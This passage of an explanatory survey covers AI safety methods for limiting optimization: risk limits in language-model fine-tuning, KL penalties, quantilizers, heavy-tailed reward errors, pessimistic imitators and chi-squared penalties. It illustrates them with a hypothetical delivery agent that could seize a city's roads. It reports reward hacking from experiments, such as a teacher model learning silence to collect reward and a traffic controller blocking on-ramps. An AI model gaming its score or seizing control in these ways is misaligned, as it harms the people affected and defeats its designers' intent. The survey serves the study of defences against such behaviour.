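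Forethought argues that training would only need to produce a rough tendency to prefer a likely, modest payment over a small chance of takeover. It recommends that companies begin by measuring how risk-averse their current systems are, so the case for the proposal is still mostly theoretical.

### Limits on risk in language-model training

There is more experimental evidence on limiting the risk of harmful answers from language models. A limit on the average harmfulness of answers can still allow many unsafe ones.

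Training can optimize CVaR directly instead of using it as a limit. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Pythia-70M, a very small model, trained with an earlier method to improve different shares of their worst answers. They scored harmlessness with a cost model, reversing the sign of its scores so that higher is better. They also had the models continue film reviews and scored how positive the continuations were, from 0 to 1. Each figure in the table is an average over the worst 20% or 80% of results.

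| Share of answers used in training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers on harmlessness and slightly improved the broader average. On film reviews, it improved the worst results but lowered the broader average. The standard deviations across random seeds were about 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.25 for film reviews, so only the improvement in harmlessness is clear.

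Liu and colleagues then trained a single model that takes the desired share as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. At shares it had not seen in training, its harmlessness scores were within 0.05 of those of models trained separately for each share. Describing the desired caution in the untrained model's prompt worked badly. That model scored 0.98 on the worst 20%, compared with 8.54 for the trained model.

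RAD, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, still allows some compensation, because it counts a position in the cost distribution as zero if the trained model has become worse there. A model can therefore meet the limit by making its mildly harmful answers much safer while its most harmful ones get worse. The CVaR version reduces this danger by putting all the weight on the highest costs.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a probability limit to stop a model from becoming less safe when developers train it for a new task. For each of a set of safe example answers, they measure a loss d, which is the fall in the logarithm of the model's probability of giving that answer. At most 5% of the examples may have a loss above 0.1.

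Training can't easily use this condition directly, because an example's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 when d passes 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the jump with a ramp that is never below it:

max(1 + 10(d − 0.1), 0)

This simplifies to 10 · max(d, 0). Training therefore requires the average of max(d, 0) to be at most 0.005. Meeting this condition guarantees the probability limit on the examples, but the condition is itself a limit on an average with negative values set to zero, much like RePO's. Removing compensation may matter more than whether the designers call the limit a probability or an average.

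The experiments started with three models trained on safe answers, which were then trained on new tasks using data in which half the examples were harmful. A classifier judged the models' answers to 700 new harmful prompts. When Qwen-3.5-4B learned grade-school mathematics without any protection, its share of harmful answers rose from 35.0% to 63.7%, and its accuracy rose from 17.0% to 63.3%. With the probability limit, the share of harmful answers was 36.0% and accuracy was 26.7%. SafeLoRA, which modifies the model after training, produced a similar share of harmful answers (35.8%) but an accuracy of only 13.5%. The probability limit therefore preserved safety and allowed some learning, but gave up most of the accuracy achieved by unprotected training.

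The experiment doesn't compare the method with an otherwise identical one that limits the plain average, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the form of the limit. The method also did less well on the most harmful answers of the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. After the mathematics training, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm score was 0.857, compared with 0.781 before it and 0.760 for SafeLoRA.

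All these losses are measured relative to the model before it learned the new task, and that model could already be quite unsafe. Entesari and Fazlyab's method kept Llama-3.1-8B close to its starting point while it learned mathematics, but the model gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the test prompts before this training and to 79.4% afterwards.

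## Does it help to keep the policy close to trusted behaviour?

Every limit on risk discussed so far lets the delivery agent seize the city's roads if it then delivers exactly 20 boxes. A rule that excludes this plan needs information beyond the box count, such as how people already behave. Human couriers almost never seize roads, so the designers could tell the agent to reach its threshold while departing as little as possible from what a courier might do.

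The record of what couriers do then serves as the trusted *base distribution*. Write P(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and π(a) for its probability under the agent's policy. An action can be a plan for a whole day. Suppose the base distribution is:

- Idle: 50%
- Plain: 49.99%
- Extreme: 0.01%, or about one day in 27 years

An agent that copied these probabilities would deliver an average of 0.4999 × 20 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 10.1 boxes a day. To reach the threshold of 20, it has to depart from them, and what it does depends on how the designers measure the departure. How they list the options no longer matters, because if they listed Extreme as nine separate routes, those routes would share its 0.01%.

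### The smallest average departure

The usual measure is *KL divergence*:

KL(π‖P) = sum over actions of π(a) · ln[π(a) / P(a)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that has zero probability under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Among all policies with E[U] ≥ t, the one with the lowest KL divergence has a simple form:

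π*(a) = P(a) · e^(βU(a)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is just large enough to bring the expected utility up to t. (If the base distribution already reaches t, then β = 0 and the agent copies it.) To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms in the formula for π* and substitute. For any policy π,

KL(π‖P) = KL(π‖π*) + β · E[U | π] − ln Z

The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least βt if π meets the threshold. So no acceptable policy has a KL divergence below βt − ln Z, which is the divergence of π*.

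The same formula gives the optimal policy in RLHF, where a language model is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this policy as the result of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In RLHF, developers fix β by choosing the size of the penalty, while for a satisficer the threshold determines it.

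Ortega and colleagues reach a similar rule with an approach much closer to Simon's. Their agent has too many policies to inspect, so it draws candidates at random from a prior distribution and stops at the first one that is good enough. That judgement depends partly on chance and partly on the candidate's utility, an aspiration level U*, and an "inverse temperature" that plays the role of β. If the agent accepts candidate a with probability e^(β(U(a) − U*)), and U* is the highest attainable utility, its choices follow the formula for π*. In a simulation with a million policies, the number of candidates inspected grew roughly in proportion to the inverse temperature, while each increase in effort added less utility than the last. The size of the search didn't depend on how many policies existed. But the prior in this theory reflects what the agent knows about where good policies are, and the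 theory doesn't require anyone to consider that prior safe.

For the delivery agent, β is about 0.0046 per box. The agent stays idle 47.2% of the time, follows Plain 51.8% of the time, and follows Extreme 0.96% of the time. This policy diverges from trusted behaviour by only 0.036 nats, but it makes Extreme 96 times as likely. Grave harm now happens about once every 104 days, and nearly half of the agent's 20 expected boxes come from those days.

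### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* separately limits how far each action's probability can rise above its base probability. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from those actions in their original proportions. (Here q is a fraction, not the lower end of an aspiration interval.) With q = 0.5, the delivery agent keeps Extreme and Plain, which together make up exactly half of the base distribution, and doubles the probability of each. It follows Plain 99.98% of the time and Extreme 0.02% of the time, which gives an expected utility of 20.2.

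A quantilizer has no built-in threshold. Designers who want one can choose the largest q for which the expected utility reaches t. In this case, that q is about 0.505.

Rescaling the top fraction can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q, so π(a) ≤ P(a)/q. This gives a limit on harm. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and c is never negative, then

expected harm = sum of π(a) · c(a) ≤ sum of [P(a)/q] · c(a)

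= (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The designers don't need to know what c is. Unlike an upper limit on boxes or a variance cap, the bound covers uncounted harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. According to MIRI, sampling from the top 10% can cause at most ten times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much.

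No other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Suppose c is 1 for one action a and 0 for all the others. A policy that obeys the bound for this c must choose a with probability at most P(a)/q, and the same reasoning applies to every action. A policy therefore maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can, as a quantilizer does.

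The limit is also a reply to Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI points out that building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a courier would hand over the job to a newly built maximizer with probability one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will do so with probability at most two in a billion, however many boxes the maximizer would deliver.

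### Why an average hides a rare action

The quantilizer follows Extreme about one forty-eighth as often as the minimum-KL policy does, even though its KL divergence from trusted behaviour is nearly 20 times as large, at 0.69 nats.

KL divergence is the average of ln[π(a)/P(a)], weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Extreme becomes 96 times as likely, but ln 96 is only about 4.6 and the agent takes Extreme less than 1% of the time, so Extreme adds only 0.044 nats. Doubling the use of Plain adds far more, because the agent then takes Plain almost all the time. In general, raising a rare action's probability from ε to p adds about p · ln(p/ε). If p is 1%, this is 0.09 nats when ε is one in a million and 0.18 nats when ε is one in ten billion.

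The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio π(a)/P(a) itself, minus 1, so it penalizes large increases much more. *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that the agent moves from some actions to others. For each measure, the table shows the policy that reaches 20 expected boxes with the smallest departure from the base distribution. The last column gives how much uncounted harm, measured in boxes, each run of Extreme would have to do for the agent to be no better than the base distribution.

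| Measure of departure | Idle | Plain | Extreme | Break-even harm, in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 49.0% | 49.99% | 1.00% | 1,000 |
| KL divergence | 47.2% | 51.8% | 0.96% | about 1,040 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 24.7% | 74.7% | 0.51% | about 2,000 |
| Largest ratio π(a)/P(a) | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.02% | about 101,000 |

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio. This limit tolerates about 100 times as much harm as a limit on KL divergence does, because the agent has to get its extra boxes by doing something ordinary more often.

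Limiting total variation from the base distribution works worst. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under any such limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the agent's expected utility. A finite limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking any action to which the base distribution gives zero probability.

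### Heavy-tailed errors

The difference between a small average departure from the base policy and a small increase in harm matters most when the agent's score can contain enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score U as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The distribution of U under the base policy is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if this distribution is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

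Their proof gives outcomes with a score above some high level x a total probability proportional to 1/x. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, and the agent raises it to 10/x:

- For x = 1,000, the chance goes from one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises by about 15 points, at a cost of 0.15 nats.
- For x = 1,000,000, the chance goes from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000. The average again rises by about 15 points, but the cost is only 0.0003 nats.

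If the chance of a score above x were e⁻ˣ, the same procedure would raise the average score by about 10 points and move the policy about 10 nats from trusted behaviour at either level. The agent couldn't get the same gain with less divergence by choosing rarer outcomes.

The formula for π* fails for a satisficer with a heavy-tailed score, because Z is infinite for every β above zero. No policy that reaches t has the lowest KL divergence, since the agent can always find another that reaches t and is closer to the base policy. If V itself is light-tailed, the high scores come from the errors, and as the KL divergence goes to zero, the true utility ends up no higher than the base policy's.

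Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that samples from the base policy and keeps only results whose score is above a threshold. They suggest this as a model of a satisficer that picks random acceptable actions. It also describes a quantilizer, with a higher threshold corresponding to a smaller q. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the accepted results falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all of them met the threshold due to a huge error. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds in this case, but the extra risk brings no gain in true utility. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, raising the threshold can increase true utility without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately prove that the damage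 from optimizing a flawed measure depends critically on the tail of its error.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat, which are more natural. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about two fairly small models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and reward in other settings, such as the profit of a trading agent, is known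 to be heavy-tailed.

Even with light tails, the good result requires the error to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. If errors are large only for middling answers, for example, a high threshold will select middling answers with inflated scores. Developers can also clip the reward, which removes the heavy tail but may create a new error. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for instance, has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

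### When the base distribution is only a model

So far we have assumed that the designers know exactly how likely a trusted person is to take each action. In practice they would train a model to imitate people and use its predictions as the base distribution. The 0.01% for Extreme might then reflect the behaviour of an occasional reckless courier, or only the model's uncertainty about couriers who would never take that action.

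Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to an imitator of trusted behaviour and still be far from the behaviour itself. Suppose real couriers never follow Extreme, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is very good by the usual standard, since the couriers' KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the couriers, because the agent sometimes follows Extreme and they never do.

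Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and favours the simpler ones. For any program that imitates a courier, a slightly longer program imitates the courier until it first snows and then maximizes the box count. Both programs make the same predictions until it snows, so the imitator has to assign some probability to the second. When snow comes, the agent can amplify that probability into a nearly optimal policy for its flawed utility function. The KL divergence this requires depends on how much code it takes to describe the utility function, the new event, and one further number related to the target utility, but not on how safely the couriers behaved. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this progress is slower than any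 computable function that grows without limit.

They looked for signs of the same weakness in an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model played both teacher and student in a conversation of 256 tokens, and training rewarded the teacher when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from the original model. With 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern, and continuing it then used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher shifted towards the same behaviour, but less successfully.

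When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher 82.3% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. A low average divergence per token can also be misleading. When conversations were longer but the total budget was still 20 nats, the teacher's average divergence per token was lower, yet it was silent a larger share of the time.

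The experiment supports only part of the theory. Training redirected an imitator towards silence, a simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. But the theorem assumes that the behaviour is simple because it is optimal, and silence was simple for other reasons. The model was also far too weak to produce the catastrophic version of the failure.

#### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that gives each action the *lowest* probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. Suppose one plausible model of a courier has the probabilities used above, and another assigns 40% to Idle, 60% to Plain and 0% to Extreme. The pessimistic imitator uses 40% for Idle, 49.99% for Plain and 0% for Extreme. These total 89.99%, so it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 10.01%.

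If the true model is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability can't exceed the true one. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same divergence of the real person. A quantilizer would benefit in the same way, since a cap of 1/q times the pessimistic probability is at least as strict as 1/q times the true one. The requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

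Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating it with several models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing. Even a perfect model of people would be only as safe as the people it imitates. If couriers ran Extreme on 1% of days, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always run Extreme.

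### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. They assume that the agent's score has some positive correlation r with true utility under the base policy. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviation there, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent has truly improved on the base policy. The closer r is to 1, the further the agent can safely depart.

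The delivery example shows how much the guarantee depends on the assumption about r. If Extreme does uncounted harm worth more than about 2,000 boxes, the correlation between boxes and true utility is negative, even though Extreme makes up only 0.01% of the base distribution, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The chi-squared policy in the earlier table breaks even at the same level of harm, so the guarantee stops exactly where that policy starts to do more harm than good. Designers who haven't seen Extreme in their data would estimate r from the other 99.99% of cases and find a perfect correlation.

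Laidlaw and colleagues also make the penalty compare *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, whereas RLHF compares the probabilities of actions in each state. They tested both changes in five environments, each with a deliberately flawed score. In the chatbot task, a large reward model stood in for true utility and a smaller one supplied the score. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, and higher is better.

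| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
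| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Any penalty was far better than none. Without one, the traffic controller raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway, leaving the drivers there stuck. Comparing occupancy rather than actions made a large difference in the glucose task, where the score put too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin at each step, keeping its actions close to those of the base policy, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

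The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the chatbot task the two differed by 0.13, while the KL result alone varied by 0.27 between seeds. The chatbot makes a single decision per prompt, so comparing occupancy there is equivalent to comparing actions. In the pandemic task, KL did better than chi-squared when the penalty compared only the states visited. The table also reports each method at its best setting, judged by true reward, which designers can't measure in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of settings, which partly answers this concern.

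*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated score, so it also starts from an assumption about r.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, studied when the quantilizer's guarantee applies and whether it helps in practice. He splits performance into the explicit score U and an implicit part I that the designers left out. If the implicit part is never above zero and averages at least −k over people's demonstrations, the harm bound implies that a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus k/q.

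The guarantee fails if the omitted part can also be an unlimited benefit. Suppose the delivery agent's van is free for emergencies when the agent stays idle, which is worth 100 boxes, and Plain causes traffic worth −100 boxes. Under the base distribution, these nearly cancel. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops Idle, so it loses the benefit and doubles the traffic, and its true performance falls to about −80. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. When the harms are limited but the benefits aren't, either imitation or maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

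His experiments used three games with misleading scores:

- In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, and a maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish.
- In Hopper, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever, which the designers didn't want.

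Carey trained quantilizers by ranking human demonstrations by the misleading score and imitating the top fraction q. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, where Carey had 3,835 demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than an agent that imitated *all* the demonstrations, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, which had just 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% gave the quantilizer very little to learn from, about four games.

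These results suggest that quantilizing protects well against a bad score, but they are only limited evidence that it produces a better agent than copying people does.

### How small can q be?

An agent that has to do something remarkable needs a small q, because people rarely do remarkable things. For the delivery agent, reducing q has these effects:

| q | Bits, log₂(1/q) | Chance of Extreme | Expected boxes |
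|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02% | 20.2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1% | 29.8 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% | 118 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 100% | 1,000 |

The column of bits comes from an objection in a 2021 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, which argues that a quantilizer is almost the same as a maximizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. If a fixed list of plans is drawn at random from the base distribution, one of the first 1/q or so will probably be in the top fraction q, and a maximizer can name its position in about log₂(1/q) bits. So the restricted maximizer does at least roughly as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, any plan that fits into n bits makes up a share of about 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q slightly below that share will do as well as that plan. The post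 concludes that quantilizers are a failure, since MIRI had already judged that restricting an AI's output wouldn't make it safe.

The comparison helps in judging a value of q. A thousand bits is only about 125 typed characters, which could be enough for instructions to do something terrible, and a q of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would make the harm bound meaningless. But the conclusion is too strong, because the equivalence covers the utility the two agents obtain and not the harm they do. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at most doubles the risk in what people already do, while a maximizer with one bit of output can choose between two plans that may both be dangerous. The second half of the argument also holds only if the base distribution favours short descriptions, and human couriers don't choose their actions that way.

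A trade-off remains between reliably doing the task and limiting expected harm. If a person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a plan good enough for the task, a quantilizer that reliably produces one may multiply the expected harm by a trillion.

Designers who suspect that the very highest-scoring plans are the dangerous ones could also discard those, a variation raised in a 2023 LessWrong question. If the delivery agent sampled from the top half of the base distribution but left out the top 0.01%, it would follow Plain every time. The harm bound would hardly change, since no probability would rise by more than a factor of 2.0004. A standard quantilizer keeps the top plans because its guarantee covers every possible harm, including harm unrelated to the score. Removing them adds an upper limit to the quantilizer, which would be a mistake if they were simply the best plans.

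### Many steps

Small risks add up when an agent acts every day. A courier with a 0.01% daily chance of running Extreme has about a 31% chance of running it at least once in ten years, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 has about a 52% chance. The minimum-KL policy has a 97% chance of doing so within one year. The quantilizer's expected harm is still at most twice the courier's if each day's harm is separate.

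Harm that comes from a combination of actions is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent can take control of the city's traffic by making ten separate requests, each harmless alone, and a courier makes each one 10% of the time. If couriers decide on each request independently, the chance that one makes all ten is one in ten billion. An agent that quantilizes every decision with q = 0.1, and ranks the request first each time, is certain to make all ten. The limit of 1/q applies to each decision, so over ten decisions it becomes 1/q¹⁰. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

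The agent could instead quantilize once over complete policies, as a resolute satisficer chooses one policy and keeps to it. With q = 0.1, its chance of making all ten requests would then be at most one in a billion. But complete policies are hard to search. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step the agent needs to make a choice that a person makes half the time. A complete policy that gets every step right has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base distribution, so the agent would have to simulate about 10³⁰ policies to find one. To follow such a policy reliably, it would also need a q of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to give any protection.

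Some problems have enough structure to make this search unnecessary. LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists two posts by Vanessa Kosoy on "quantilal control", which extends quantilizing to worlds with finitely many states. Her algorithm finds the policy in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing. But it relies on the hidden costs of different rounds being independent, and the ten requests seem to violate that assumption because they do harm only together.
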